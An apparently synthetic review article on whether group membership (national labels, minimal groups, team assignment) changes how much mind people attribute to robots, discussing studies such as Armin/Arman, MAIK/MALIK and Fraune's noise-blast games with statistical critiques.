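# Ingroup and Outgroup Effects in How People See Robots' Minds

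## Background: group membership and the minds people see in others

Mind attribution, also called mind perception, is the judgement that something can think, plan, feel or be aware. People make this judgement about one another, and also about infants, animals, gods and machines. Nobody can observe another mind directly, so people go by cues such as a face, a voice or a way of moving. They also go by group membership, and generally see more mind in members of their own group than in outsiders. Researchers have tested whether the same holds for robots by giving robots national or arbitrary labels, by putting them on people's teams, and by colouring them so that viewers assign them a race. These experiments take most of their methods and theory from older research on how people see other people.

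### Agency and experience

Much of the work on robots' minds builds on one short paper, *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007), which examined whether people treat mind as a single quantity that things have more or less of. People answered an online survey about thirteen characters. Seven were living humans, including a fetus, a baby, a man in a persistent vegetative state and the respondent. The rest were a frog, a family dog, a wild chimpanzee, a dead woman, God, and Kismet, a robot that responds to people with its gaze, facial expressions and babbling.

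Each survey dealt with one of eighteen mental capacities. Respondents compared the characters two at a time, 78 pairs in all, on a five-point scale. Gray and colleagues printed the wording in the paper's supplement. For pain, respondents judged which character was "more capable of experiencing physical or emotional pain". For thought, they judged which was more capable of thinking, and for embarrassment, which was more capable of experiencing it.

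The researchers used 2,399 completed surveys to calculate each character's average score on each capacity. They then ran a factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions behind many correlated ratings, and found two, experience and agency. Experience, which concerns feeling, included hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment and joy. Agency, which concerns thinking, planning and acting on purpose, included self-control, morality, memory, recognizing emotions, planning, communication and thought. Experience accounted for 88% of the variance and agency for 8%. Respondents rated God high on agency and low on experience.

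Some capacities belong much more clearly to one dimension than others do. Hunger loaded almost entirely on experience (.97, against .15 on agency) and self-control almost entirely on agency, but consciousness loaded .71 on experience and .69 on agency. Asking people whether a robot is conscious therefore involves both dimensions about equally.

The two dimensions also correlated with different moral judgements. Respondents thought characters that ranked higher on agency deserved more punishment for causing a death (a correlation of .82, against .22 for experience). They found it more painful to harm characters that ranked higher on experience (.85, against .26 for agency). Gray and colleagues concluded that people link agency to responsibility and experience to rights. Liking a character and wanting to save it from destruction correlated with both dimensions.

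These correlations run across thirteen very different beings. People who see more feeling in a baby than in a frog would also rather spare the baby, but this doesn't establish that a person who credits one robot with slightly more feeling than another will treat the first robot better. The two-part structure is also not universal. Willard and McNamara (2019), in *The Minds of God(s) and Humans*, found agency and experience in American and Canadian samples, but in Fiji they found three factors, with the extra one containing items about social relationships.

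### Groups, including ones made in the laboratory

A person's ingroup is a group they see themselves as belonging to, and an outgroup is one they see themselves as outside. According to social identity theory, which the psychologists Henri Tajfel and John Turner developed in the 1970s, people draw part of their sense of who they are from the groups they belong to. They therefore want those groups to compare well with others, and they rate and treat their own group better, a tendency known as ingroup bias. According to the theory, this bias can arise without conflict between the groups and should be stronger in people who care more about their membership.

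The bias also affects the emotions people see in others. The psychologist Jacques-Philippe Leyens and his colleagues found that people attribute fewer complex emotions, such as compassion and remorse, to outgroups than to their own group. They named this infrahumanization, a mild form of dehumanization that people can show without calling anyone an animal. Dehumanization means denying people human qualities, including a full mind.

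A difference like this is hard to explain in real groups, because nations and races come with histories, stereotypes and unequal amounts of contact, any of which might lower the ratings. The minimal-group method removes these influences by sorting strangers on some trivial basis, such as whether they overestimate or underestimate the number of dots on a screen, or which of two painters they prefer. The experimenter then looks for bias between the new groups. Dunham (2018) argued in *Mere Membership* that bias under these conditions cannot come from rich social learning, and that its early appearance in development suggests a strong human predisposition to favour the ingroup.

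Hong and Ratner (2021), in *Minimal but Not Meaningless*, pointed out that seemingly arbitrary group labels can imply more than membership. If people take "overestimator" as a hint about someone's character, a difference in ratings may reflect that hint rather than group membership.

### How human a face must look

Researchers can measure how readily people see a mind by showing them faces that are part person and part doll. In *The Tipping Point of Animacy*, Looser and Wheatley (2010) blended human faces with mannequin faces in small steps. The impression of life appeared at a consistent point close to the human end of the series rather than building up evenly, and viewers took it from the eyes more than from any other feature.

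Hackel, Looser and Van Bavel (2014), in *Group membership alters the threshold for mind perception*, used such blends and varied what participants believed about them. Participants rated how much each face had a mind. The scale ran from 1 (definitely no mind) to 7 (definitely a mind), according to *Democrats, republicans see each other as mindless—unless they pose a threat* (Devitt, 2014), a New York University press release. The researchers used the ratings to calculate a threshold, the point in the series at which a face was equally likely to be seen as having a mind or not. A higher threshold means that a face had to look more human before participants saw a mind in it.

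The first experiment used minimal groups. *Group membership shapes mind perception*, the researchers' summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), reports that a face with an ingroup label had to be 63% human before it seemed to have a mind, while a face with an outgroup label had to be 67% human. The difference of four percentage points is modest, but the two groups differed only in their laboratory labels.

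In the second experiment, New York University students rated faces that supposedly came from their own university or from Boston University. Only students who identified strongly with New York University set a higher threshold for the Boston faces, much as social identity theory predicts.

The third experiment, which the researchers ran online in May 2012 during the American presidential campaign, examined the role of threat. Democrats and Republicans rated faces that supposedly came from student members of the two parties. Strong partisans again needed the other party's faces to look more human before they saw minds in them. Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how much the other party threatened their own. Those who felt more threatened had lower thresholds for the other party's faces, meaning they saw minds in their opponents more readily. SPSP's summary gives the example of soldiers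 on a battlefield, who have good reason to detect enemy minds and think about enemy plans.

Participants answered the threat question after rating the faces, and the researchers did not manipulate threat, so the link is a correlation. People who readily see minds in their opponents might find them more threatening as a result. Hackel and colleagues also asked about mind as a whole, which leaves open whether threat raises perceived agency, perceived experience or both. *Two motivations for two dimensions of mind* (2014), which reports four studies on outgroups, suggests that the answer depends on motive, because people attend to different dimensions of an outgroup's mind when they want to get along with it than when they want to deal with it effectively.

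Krumhuber, Swiderska and colleagues (2015), in *Real or Artificial?*, applied the method to ethnic groups in two countries. A graphic artist gave photographs of men's faces an artificial skin texture without altering their shape, and the researchers blended each photograph with its artificial version in a series of eleven images. In the first experiment, 33 White British students in Cardiff and 44 Indian students at Karnatak University rated White faces. In the second, 66 other Indian students rated either South Asian or White faces. All participants judged whether the faces were alive, could feel pain, could form a plan and had a mind, and separately rated how pleasant the faces looked. The thresholds below are positions in the series, where 1 is fully artificial, 6 is halfway and 11 is the untouched photograph.

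| Question | British raters, White faces (first experiment) | Indian raters, White faces (first experiment) | Indian raters, South Asian faces (second experiment) | Indian raters, White faces (second experiment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alive | 6.96 | 7.28 | 6.58 | 7.88 |
| Can feel pain | 7.06 | 7.63 | 6.59 | 8.02 |
| Can form a plan | 6.81 | 8.09 | 6.37 | 7.82 |
| Has a mind | 6.83 | 7.26 | 6.02 | 7.94 |

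Outgroup faces had the higher threshold in every row. The first experiment provides weaker evidence than the second. When its questions were tested separately, only the one about planning showed a statistically reliable difference, and the difference for pain fell just short. Because it compared people in different countries, its results may also reflect different habits in using rating scales. The second experiment avoids that problem because students at one university rated both kinds of face, and all four of its differences were reliable. However, the degrees of freedom in its statistics imply that only 45 of the 66 participants were included in the comparison of thresholds. Indian students also see more South Asian faces than White ones in daily life, so familiarity might explain some of the difference that the researchers attribute to group bias.

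In the first experiment, the raters' empathy with other ethnic groups, measured by questionnaire, also mattered. Indian students who scored low needed a White face to reach position 8.89 before it seemed alive, while high scorers needed only 6.33. Empathy made no difference among the British students, for whom the same faces were ingroup.

The pattern reversed at the artificial end of the series. Indian students in the second experiment rated the most artificial White faces as more able to feel pain than the most artificial South Asian ones, and there was a similar reversal between the two countries in the first experiment. Krumhuber and colleagues interpret this as people guarding the borders of their own group, judging a doubtful case more strictly when it might belong to that group. Few robots have faces that anyone would confuse with a photograph. If a robot belongs at the artificial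 end, the second experiment gives some reason to expect that an ingroup label will make people see less mind in it.

### Computers as social actors

The expectation that group bias would carry over to machines came from a different line of research. In the 1990s Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues at Stanford University argued that people apply the same social rules to computers as to other people, a position called "computers are social actors". Schechtman's *Media Inequality* describes their method. They took a robust finding from social psychology, replaced one of the people with a computer, reran the experiment and showed that the results were much the same.

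Politeness is the best-known case. People rate a computer tutor more favourably in its presence, and according to Aharoni and Fridlund (2007), who reviewed the finding, they can do so without realising it. Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, collected other examples, including experiments where people applied gender stereotypes to computers and returned favours to them.

In *Can computers be teammates?* (1996), Nass and colleagues had 56 people work with a computer. They varied whether the person and the computer shared a team identity and whether they were interdependent. People who were told that they depended on the computer came to see it as a teammate. They also thought it more similar to themselves, saw themselves as more cooperative and were more open to its influence. The researchers concluded that teaming up with another human has the same effects.

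This is strong evidence that people favour ingroup machines in their behaviour, but much weaker evidence that they attribute more mind to them. Nass and Moon held that people respond to computers "mindlessly", meaning that social cues trigger well-learned habits without much thought. They explicitly rejected anthropomorphism, or attributing human traits to nonhuman things, as an explanation. On their account, a person can be polite to a computer, side with it and take its advice while believing that it has no mind. If they are right, people should treat robots on their own team better, but there is no particular reason to expect people to give those robots higher scores for the capacity to feel pain or plan.

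### Mind, liking and treatment

Attributing mind to something, liking it and treating it well are separate outcomes, and a study can find one without the others. Researchers measure mind attribution by asking people what the thing can think or feel, and liking by asking how pleasant, warm or appealing it is. They measure treatment by looking at whom people help, whose advice they follow and whom they spare from harm.

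Studies of how people see other humans already show that seeing a mind in someone, liking them and treating them well don't always go together. Partisans who felt threatened saw minds in their opponents more readily, but probably not because they liked them more. In the first experiment by Krumhuber and colleagues, British students found the more artificial faces more pleasant than Indian students did, but Indian students attributed more mind to the most artificial ones. Seeing more mind also doesn't always lead to kinder treatment. Gray and colleagues found that perceived agency was closely tied to deserving punishment, so a person who thinks a robot is more capable of planning may blame it more when something goes wrong.

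The same care applies to robots. When German participants rate a robot with a German or a Turkish name, their ratings may be about its mind, its warmth or only its design. When players decide whether a human or a robot gets an unpleasant blast of noise, their choice shows how they treat the two, whatever they think the robot can feel.

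## Experiments that give a robot a group label

Researchers can test whether a robot's group affects how much mind people see in it by keeping the robot the same and changing only what people believe about it. Dieta Kuchenbrandt of Bielefeld University in Germany co-authored three such studies between 2012 and 2014, two of them with Friederike Eyssel. Two of the three gave robots a nationality, and the other put a robot in an arbitrary group. In all three, participants attributed more human qualities to the ingroup robot.

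### Armin and Arman

Eyssel and Kuchenbrandt (2012), in *Social categorization of social robots*, recruited 78 German students, who believed they were helping to improve a prototype. Jarrett (2012) describes the procedure in *Robot prejudice*, a summary for the British Psychological Society. All the students saw the same pictures. Half were told that the robot was named Armin, a typical German first name, and that its developers were in Germany. The other half were told that it was named Arman, a typical Turkish name, and that it came from a Turkish university. Turks are the largest minority group in Germany.

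Students who rated Armin saw more mind in the robot than students who rated Arman. They also found it warmer and better designed, felt closer to it and were more willing to live with it. Eyssel and Kuchenbrandt concluded that people favour a robot from their own group and also anthropomorphize it more.

The pictures were identical, so students who preferred Armin's design were responding to the name and the place of origin. If a label raises every rating, it may do so by creating a good general impression, which psychologists call a halo effect, and the higher rating for mind may be part of that. Eyssel and Kuchenbrandt counted both warmth and mind attribution as forms of anthropomorphism, so only part of their broader conclusion concerns mind.

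Jarrett regretted that the researchers had not measured the students' prejudice against Turkish people. They could then have checked whether unprejudiced students also preferred Armin. If so, shared nationality would be a more likely explanation than hostility to Turks. It would also have helped to measure how strongly the students identified as German, because in Hackel and colleagues' experiment with university labels, only students who identified strongly with their own university showed the bias.

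The sample was also fairly small. With 39 students in each group, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference is at least about 0.64 standard deviations. An experiment this size often misses smaller differences and tends to overestimate the ones it detects.

### An arbitrary group for a NAO robot

To avoid the stereotypes that come with national labels, Kuchenbrandt, Eyssel and colleagues (2013) used the minimal-group method with 45 participants in *When a Robot's Group Membership Matters*. They assigned NAO, a small humanoid robot, to the participant's own group or to the other one, based on features with no social meaning.

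They also measured anthropomorphism indirectly, by timing responses to words. People can adjust their answer when a researcher asks whether a robot has feelings, but they have less control over how quickly they respond to a word. Such measures assume that people respond faster to a word they already link with what they have in mind. Ten words named primary emotions such as joy, fear, pain and anger, which people also attribute to animals. Ten named secondary emotions such as hope, admiration, guilt and shame, which people tend to regard as uniquely human. Another 24 words, such as "butter", "sailboat" and "fence", were distractors. Research on infrahumanization uses the same division between primary and secondary emotions.

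Participants who shared a group with NAO anthropomorphized it more and evaluated it more positively. They were also more willing to interact with robots in general, so this trivial connection with one robot seems to have improved their attitude to robots as a whole.

Each word list contains about as many unpleasant emotions as pleasant ones, which offers some protection against the halo effect that complicates the Armin and Arman results. If sharing a group with NAO had only made participants think well of it, they should have linked it more readily with love and hope, but not with contempt and bitterness.

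Response times also have a weakness, because they can show that people link a robot with a word but not what kind of link it is. Someone might respond quickly to "fear" because a robot frightens them, without thinking that the robot can be afraid. They might also respond quickly while firmly believing that NAO has no feelings.

With 45 people in two groups, the experiment could reliably detect only large differences, of roughly 0.85 standard deviations or more. The researchers removed the slowest 1.8% of responses (about 2.6 to 15.8 seconds). They also dropped four of the ten traits in one rating scale (hard-hearted, shallow, rude and cold) because those traits made the scale less reliable. Both practices are common, but they give researchers more ways to get a positive result by chance, which could matter in a sample this small.

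Even so, this experiment is the best evidence of the three that a bare group label is enough, because NAO's group gave participants no information about who had built the robot. But as Hong and Ratner warn about minimal groups, participants may still read something into an arbitrary label.

### MAIK and MALIK

In *Would you like to play with me?* (Häring, Kuchenbrandt and André, 2014), 38 German participants each played a card game at a touch-screen table with two NAO robots. One robot had a typical German name, MAIK, and the other had a typical Arab name, MALIK. The experimenter said that German students had programmed MAIK's artificial intelligence and that Egyptian guest students had programmed MALIK's. Each robot wore a sticker of the matching national flag. Egyptian students were visiting the laboratory at the time, which made the story more believable.

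The game had 21 rounds. In each round, one player drew an adjective, the other two each offered a noun to go with it, and the first player gave a point to whoever offered the better noun. Both robots followed a fixed script and behaved the same way.

The researchers also varied the robots' roles, with MAIK as the partner and MALIK as the rival for 18 participants and the reverse for the other 20. Participants could enter a lottery for 50 euros if they and their partner together scored more than twice as many points as the rival. Reversing the roles separates the robot's nationality from its role in the game, which the Armin and Arman experiment could not do.

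Afterwards, participants rated each robot from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very"). Nine questions adapted from Gray and colleagues measured how much of a mind participants saw in the robot. The questions covered hunger, joy, pain, fear, hope, awareness, personality, a will of its own and a soul.

| Rating, 1 to 7 | MAIK ("German") | MALIK ("Egyptian") | Test of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind | 2.22 | 2.06 | F(1, 36) = 4.04, p = .05, η² = .10 |
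| Competence | 4.84 | 4.58 | F(1, 36) = 3.31, p = .08, η² = .08 |
| Closeness, with MAIK as partner | 3.69 | 2.87 | t(17) = 3.00, p = .01 |
| Closeness, with MALIK as partner | 2.89 | 3.23 | t(19) = −1.01, p = .33 |

The result for mind fell just short of significance at the usual 5% level, with an F of 4.04 where this many participants require 4.11. The label accounted for 10% of the variation in how each person's two ratings differed (the effect size, η²). Relative to the spread of ratings between people, the gap of 0.16 points was only about 0.15 standard deviations. If the labels in the Armin and Arman experiment had an effect that small, Eyssel and Kuchenbrandt would have needed about 700 students in each group to detect it reliably.

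Participants also credited both robots with very little mind. On a scale that starts at 1, MAIK's average was about a fifth of the way up and MALIK's was slightly lower. A typical participant thought that neither robot could feel much, though MAIK could perhaps feel a little more. It is accurate to say that people "attributed more mind" to the German robot, but readers could easily take this to mean that people thought it had a mind.

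Most of the nine questions concern experience, and none covers planning, memory or thought. The competence scale (efficient, skilful, confident and competent) comes closer to agency, but it rates how well a robot performs rather than whether it thinks. Participants rated both robots above the midpoint for competence.

Häring and colleagues expected people to view the outgroup robot, MALIK, more favorably after playing as its partner, in line with research showing that cooperative contact reduces prejudice between human groups. Partnering with MALIK did not change its ratings for mind or competence. It did affect closeness, which followed a different pattern from perceived mind: participants felt closer to MAIK than to MALIK only when MAIK was their partner.

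The researchers also measured how participants treated the robots. In each of seven rounds, participants gave a point to one robot by choosing its noun, and a four-to-three split in their partner's favour was enough to qualify for the lottery. On average, participants partnered with MAIK gave it 1.71 more points than its rival, and those partnered with MALIK gave it 0.90 more. Häring and colleagues compared each lead with the one-point minimum needed to qualify. MAIK's lead was significantly higher (p = .03) and MALIK's was not significantly different (p = .80), so they concluded that participants cooperated more with the ingroup robot.

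However, one significant result and one non-significant result do not establish that the two groups of participants differed. A direct comparison, calculated from the published means and standard deviations, gives a t of about 1.6 and a p-value of about .11. The scoring also casts doubt on Häring and colleagues' suggestion that people favoured MAIK so strongly that they risked losing the game. The script gave every participant eight points and each robot three points from the other robot, so a robot could overtake the participant only by receiving at least six of the seven points. MAIK received between four and five on average.

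Many participants could also have guessed what the researchers were testing, because they met both robots at once and heard or saw the robots' nationalities in three forms. This could have increased the difference if they tried to give the expected answer, or reduced it if they tried not to seem prejudiced. The Armin and Arman experiment was less open to this problem because each student rated only one robot. The two robots in the word game also differed in more than nationality, since guest students had supposedly programmed one of them. The game involved matching words, presumably in German, so participants had a practical reason to expect less of a robot whose programmers came from abroad.

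Häring and colleagues acknowledged that stereotypes about Germans and Egyptians might have influenced the ratings. They argued that group membership was probably the main cause, because the minimal-group experiment with NAO had produced a similar bias without any stereotypes. The NAO result makes that plausible, but it shows only that an arbitrary label can have an effect. A national label could still work mainly through stereotypes.

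### "Made in" effects

A robot's nationality can affect how people judge it as a product. Marketing researchers have long studied the country-of-origin effect, in which people judge goods by where they come from. A student who admires German engineering might prefer Armin for the same reason they would prefer a German car. People also overrate what their own group makes, and Eyssel and Kuchenbrandt cited a 1964 paper by Ferguson on that subject. They also treated the robot as a product when they suggested that a company selling one robot in several countries should give it a local-sounding name in each.

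Spatola, Anier and colleagues (2019), in *National Stereotypes and Robots' Perception*, tested the effect of labelling robots with countries other than the participants' own. They showed 139 French participants pictures of four robots: a headless industrial machine, a mechanical humanoid, a simplified ("iconic") humanoid and a very lifelike humanoid. They told each participant that all four had been assembled in the same country, either Canada, Spain, Russia or Turkey. They chose these countries after a pretest showed that French people's stereotypes of them differed in warmth and competence. Participants then rated the robots on warmth, competence and discomfort, and on traits that separate humans from machines or from animals.

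Participants rated robots as warmer when they considered the robots' country of origin warmer. The effect was strongest for the mechanical humanoid, which seemed warmer and more human when it came from Canada or Spain than when it came from Russia or Turkey. The iconic humanoid also seemed warmer when it came from a warm country, but the difference was smaller. Country made no difference to ratings of the industrial robot. The effect reversed on one measure for the most humanlike robot, which participants gave fewer uniquely human traits when it came from a warm country. Spatola and colleagues suggested that this robot made people uncomfortable, and that a warm country had led them to expect something more pleasant.

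Participants also placed three of the four robots on the less human side of the scale, and the fourth, the iconic humanoid, at about the middle. Most of the traits are not directly about mind, although some, such as being emotional, come close.

Spatola and colleagues reported that a country's competence affected how uniquely human the different robots seemed, with F(3, 133) = 2.17 and p = .048. But an F of 2.17 with those degrees of freedom gives a p-value of about .09. The effects of a country's warmth are better supported.

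Spatola and colleagues argued, for three reasons, that their results were not an ordinary country-of-origin effect. All the countries were foreign, so participants could not have been favouring their own. Participants also said they knew little about the countries' technology, averaging 17 out of 100 for technology in general and 5 out of 100 for robotics. And country-of-origin effects usually concern qualities such as safety and robustness, not warmth. The second reason is weak, because people who know little about a country's industry can still hold strong opinions about it. The third is better, since a belief about Spanish factories would not obviously make a Spanish robot seem more emotional.

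Their results matter for the German experiments because they show that a national label can change how human a robot seems even when no ingroup is involved. Turkey was one of the two countries that French participants considered less warm. If German students had a similar stereotype, they might have given Arman lower ratings for that reason alone. Researchers could test this by giving German students a robot from a foreign country they admire. If the students rate it as highly as Armin, stereotypes about the country matter more than group membership.

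### The missing neutral robot

Each of the three German experiments compared an ingroup robot with an outgroup robot, and none included a robot without a label. A gap between Armin and Arman could therefore mean that the German label led students to see more mind in a robot than they would have without a label, that the Turkish label led them to see less, or both. Seeing less mind in the outgroup robot would be closer to dehumanization.

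The mind ratings only hint at whether the 0.16-point gap arose because participants rated MAIK higher or MALIK lower than they would have rated an unlabelled NAO. MALIK averaged 2.06 on a scale that begins at 1, so participants had little room to mark it down and plenty of room to raise MAIK. But an unlabelled NAO might have scored 2.1, 2.2 or something else, and without that figure the gap could have come from either direction.

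An unlabelled robot works as a neutral control only if people don't assign it a nationality themselves, so researchers need to check whether they do. *From "Made In" to Mukokuseki* (2024) studied this question with raters in the United States and Japan, who judged robots by their appearance. "Mukokuseki" is a Japanese word meaning "without nationality", often used for animated characters who don't appear to come from any particular country. The study found evidence of both "made in" effects and mukokuseki effects, which suggests that a robot's looks can point to a country in some cases and to none in others.

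The mukokuseki effects may also limit how far the three experiments apply to robots outside the laboratory. When people see a machine as coming from nowhere in particular, an ingroup bias may depend on someone giving it a nationality through a name, a flag or a story, as the researchers did in the two experiments with national labels. Companies and governments sometimes do the same. Saudi Arabia granted citizenship to Sophia, a humanoid robot from Hong Kong, and Spatola and colleagues asked how people would combine the Saudi and Hong Kong labels.

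### Later tests with accents and faces

More recent experiments have given robots a nationality through their speech or appearance. *Stereotypical nationality representations in HRI* (human-robot interaction), a 2023 paper from KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, describes several. In an online survey, 80 people judged a virtual robot with different accents in English and different faces. The accents in particular affected how competent and likeable it seemed, much as accents affect judgements of people. Another 74 people then interacted with a physical robot that had one of four nationalities from the survey. The national stereotypes disappeared, or were too weak to detect beside the general quality of the interaction. An online version with a virtual robot gave the same result, so the change did not come from meeting a robot in person.

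The KTH researchers measured competence, likeability and human-likeness, so they did not test mind attribution directly. But their results suggest that the label may have had more influence in the Armin and Arman experiment, which used pictures, than it would have had after a conversation. The MAIK and MALIK result suggests otherwise, since a small difference in mind ratings appeared after 21 rounds of play, but that difference was borderline and the robots' flags stayed in view throughout.

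The Stockholm experiment also produced a result that runs against ingroup bias. Swedish participants rated the robot with a Swedish accent as less competent than the international participants did, although they remembered more facts from its presentation. Earlier studies that the KTH researchers review are similarly mixed:

- In a 2007 study by Dahlbäck and colleagues, Swedish and American participants preferred a voice with their own accent, even for information about the other country.
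- Niculescu and colleagues (2008) found that Singaporeans considered a virtual assistant with a British accent more polite than one with a Singaporean accent.
- Haring and colleagues (2014), a different group from Häring's, had Australian and Japanese participants interact with a robot that looked like a Japanese woman. The Australians anthropomorphized it more, liked it more and trusted it more in an economic game.
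- In a 2022 study by Obremski and colleagues, Germans were more negative than native English speakers about a robot that spoke English with a German accent.

Haring and colleagues' result is the most relevant to mind perception because it includes anthropomorphism, and it goes in the opposite direction to the German experiments. Haring's team thought Japanese participants might be more sceptical because they were more used to robots. The KTH researchers suggested instead that people who were not Japanese found the robot more convincing as a Japanese woman. That resembles Krumhuber and colleagues' suggestion that people are stricter about doubtful cases that might belong to their own group. An accent or a face, unlike a name or a flag, can be a poor imitation, and members of the group are the most likely to notice.

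*Evaluating Biases for Robots Presenting with Perceived National Identities* (2026) reports two experiments in which Americans watched a robot whose way of speaking to them signalled a nationality. One compared an American robot with a Mexican one, and the other compared an American robot with a Chinese one. Participants clearly favoured the American version, while results for the Mexican and Chinese versions were mixed. This supports the German finding that people rate an ingroup robot more highly, in a different country and with different outgroups. It is weaker evidence that people attribute more mind to an ingroup robot, since they can favour a robot without thinking it can feel more.

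The participants in these two experiments were all American, so a preference for the American robot could reflect loyalty to their own group, a stereotype that most people share or the ease of following a familiar accent. An unfamiliar accent takes more effort to follow even when listeners understand every word. The same problem affects the Armin and Arman experiment, where all the participants were German. Researchers could separate these explanations by having people from each robot's country rate both robots. If Turkish students saw more mind in Arman and German students saw more mind in Armin, shared stereotypes about engineering could not explain the result.

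## Experiments that put robots on people's teams

Most experiments that gave a robot a group label mainly asked participants for their opinion of the robot. Putting a robot on a participant's team or an opposing team allows a stricter test, because researchers can observe how participants treat the robot and then ask them how much it can think or feel. If people treat robot teammates better because they see more mind in them, team membership should affect both measures.

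### The noise-blast game

The longest series of these experiments uses a game in which players blast each other with unpleasant noise. In *Our Robots, Our Team*, Fraune (2020) ran it with 81 students at New Mexico State University.

The students came to the laboratory four at a time. The experimenter randomly split them into two pairs and gave each pair two robots, forming two teams that competed against each other. Every student and robot wore a red or blue armband. The students introduced themselves to one another, and each pair then went into the next room to meet its robot teammates. For 45 of the students, these were NAOs, which introduced themselves by name in spoken English. The other 36 got iRobot Creates, which had the flat, round, wheeled body of a Roomba vacuum cleaner and only beeped.

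The players then sat in separate rooms and guessed the prices of items such as a couch or a watch. The experimenter said that the computer averaged each team's guesses and that the team closer to the real price won the round. One member of the winning team, supposedly picked at random, then chose how loud a noise each of the eight players would hear, including themselves. The levels ran from 80 to 135 decibels in steps of five. A chart described 80 decibels as ordinary piano practice, 120 as the threshold of pain and 135 as a live rock band. No two players could receive the same level, so participants couldn't avoid the choice by treating everyone equally.

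The experimenter had staged nearly all of this. Each student played alone against simulated players, won half of the rounds and assigned noise four times. Nobody heard anything above 100 decibels. The students expected a final round with noises of up to 165 decibels, but the experimenter stopped the game before that round, so they filled in the questionnaires while they still thought of themselves as part of a team.

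The experimenter told participants that the robots heard much as humans do, because they were built to interact with the real world, and that the noise was about as unpleasant for robots as for people. This instruction is important for interpreting the results, because without it participants could have reasonably assumed that a machine wouldn't mind and given the robots all the loudest noises.

### Robot teammates before human opponents

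Fraune and two colleagues first used the game with robots in 2017. The robots, called Mugbots, were less than a foot tall and looked like upside-down cups with heads and eyes. Participants gave softer noise to their own team than to the other team, and softer noise to humans than to robots. Team mattered more than whether a player was human, so participants gave human opponents louder noise than robot teammates.

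A follow-up with 102 participants varied whether humans were a minority, half or a majority of the participant's own four-member team. The results were the same in all three cases. This is a little surprising, because *Sharing a work team with robots* (2020) suggests that adding a robot to a work team can make people identify with the team less, and that humans in the minority can feel that their identity is threatened. The two findings are compatible, since a person might feel less attached to a mixed team and still prefer it to its rivals. The game also always gives the team a direct rival, which most workplaces don't.

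In the 2020 experiment with NAOs, which are talking humanoids, and Creates, which are beeping discs, Fraune again found that team membership had a very large effect on noise. Partial eta squared, a measure of effect size that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.589 for team membership and 0.181 for being human rather than a robot. Participants again gave softer noise to robot teammates than to human opponents, whether the robots were NAOs or Creates. Appearance made a smaller difference, though participants did treat NAOs more like humans than they treated Creates.

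In the earlier experiments, participants distinguished between humans and robots more on their own team than on the other team. Fraune offers two explanations. One is outgroup homogeneity, the tendency to see members of another group as alike. The other, from social identity theory, is that a robot is an unusual member of a kind of group that is mostly human, so it may benefit less from belonging. However, the pattern was absent in the 2020 noise data (F = 0.02, p = .880), where being on the participant's team reduced the noise robots received about as much as it did for humans.

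Collins, Fraune and colleagues (2024), in *Ties That Bind*, repeated the game in Japan, with two students and two robots on each team, and compared the results with those from the United States. Like the Americans, Japanese participants favoured the humans and robots on their own team and distinguished more between teammates than between opponents. They anthropomorphized the robots more than the Americans did and treated them more positively.

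That last result seems to link seeing more in a robot with treating it well. But it comes from comparing two countries, which differ in many other ways, including how people use rating scales. It also conflicts with what Haring's team found with a robot that looked like a Japanese woman, and neither study settles whether people in Japan generally see more mind in robots.

### Kinder treatment without more mind

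After the game, Fraune's participants rated each kind of player on agency and experience. Agency covered thinking, having goals, acting on purpose, planning and being highly conscious. Experience covered pain, pleasure and complex feelings. The scale ran from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very much"), with 4 marked "average human" so that participants would hold humans and robots to the same standard. Participants also reported whether they thought the noise had caused the players pain, how much they liked the players and how much they felt part of a group with them.

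| Average rating, 1 to 7 | Human teammates | Robot teammates | Human opponents | Robot opponents | Effect of team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | 5.66 | 3.67 | 5.46 | 3.92 | F = 0.00, p = .954 |
| Agency | 5.72 | 4.22 | 5.54 | 4.36 | F = 0.06, p = .813 |
| Felt pain from the noise | 3.53 | 3.68 | 3.25 | 3.73 | F = 0.63, p = .431 |
| Liking | 6.20 | 5.64 | 5.57 | 5.32 | F = 17.34, p < .001 |
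| Feeling part of a group | 5.41 | 4.49 | 3.73 | 3.59 | F = 51.93, p < .001 |

Team membership had no detectable effect on ratings of agency or experience, although the same people had just given their own team much softer noise. Sample size is unlikely to be the reason, because all 81 participants rated all four kinds of player, which gave the experiment an 80% chance of detecting a within-person difference as small as about 0.3 standard deviations.

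Fraune mistakenly wrote that participants saw more experience and agency in robot teammates than in human opponents. In the paper's averages, robot teammates scored 3.67 for experience and 4.22 for agency, while human opponents scored 5.46 and 5.54. Both differences are large and statistically significant. Anyone who read only the text would conclude that being on the same team can make people see more mind in a robot with the body of a vacuum cleaner than in a student on the other team. The tables contain other errors, including an impossible effect size above 1, but the experience averages agree with one another and with the paper's separate finding that participants saw much more mind in humans than in robots.

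The test of team membership also averages over humans and robots, though the effect went in opposite directions for the two. Human teammates scored 0.20 points higher on experience than human opponents, while robot teammates scored 0.25 points lower than robot opponents. The difference between these two effects was significant (F = 4.61, p = .035). Fraune didn't report a separate test for robots, so the drop of 0.25 may be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that joining a team makes a robot seem more able to feel. The agency ratings tend in the same direction.

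A drop could have at least two causes. People may judge a robot on their own team more strictly, as the Indian students in Krumhuber and colleagues' study did with the most artificial faces of their own ethnic group. Alternatively, participants may have compared each robot with the human beside it, and a human teammate they liked and identified with sets a higher standard than an opponent.

Participants liked robot teammates and human opponents about equally (5.64 against 5.57, F = 0.01, p = .924). They still gave louder noise to the human opponents, in whom they saw far more mind than in the robots. They did, however, feel more part of a group with the robot teammates than with the human opponents.

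Perceived mind and treatment still went together in this game when humans were compared with robots. Participants saw more mind in humans and also gave them softer noise. The two measures did not follow the same pattern across teams.

Fraune found that participants who credited their robot teammates with more agency gave them softer noise, with a modest correlation of −.25 (p = .025). Experience showed no such correlation. Gray and colleagues' survey would suggest the opposite, since it linked reluctance to harm a character mainly to experience. The agency result may come from usefulness, which was more strongly related to the noise robot teammates received (−.33), since a robot that can plan is a better partner in a guessing game. The result may also be due to chance, because testing four ratings against four kinds of player makes sixteen correlations, and one in twenty such tests will look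 significant when there is no real effect. None of the ratings predicted how much noise participants gave their opponents.

### What the noise blasts measure

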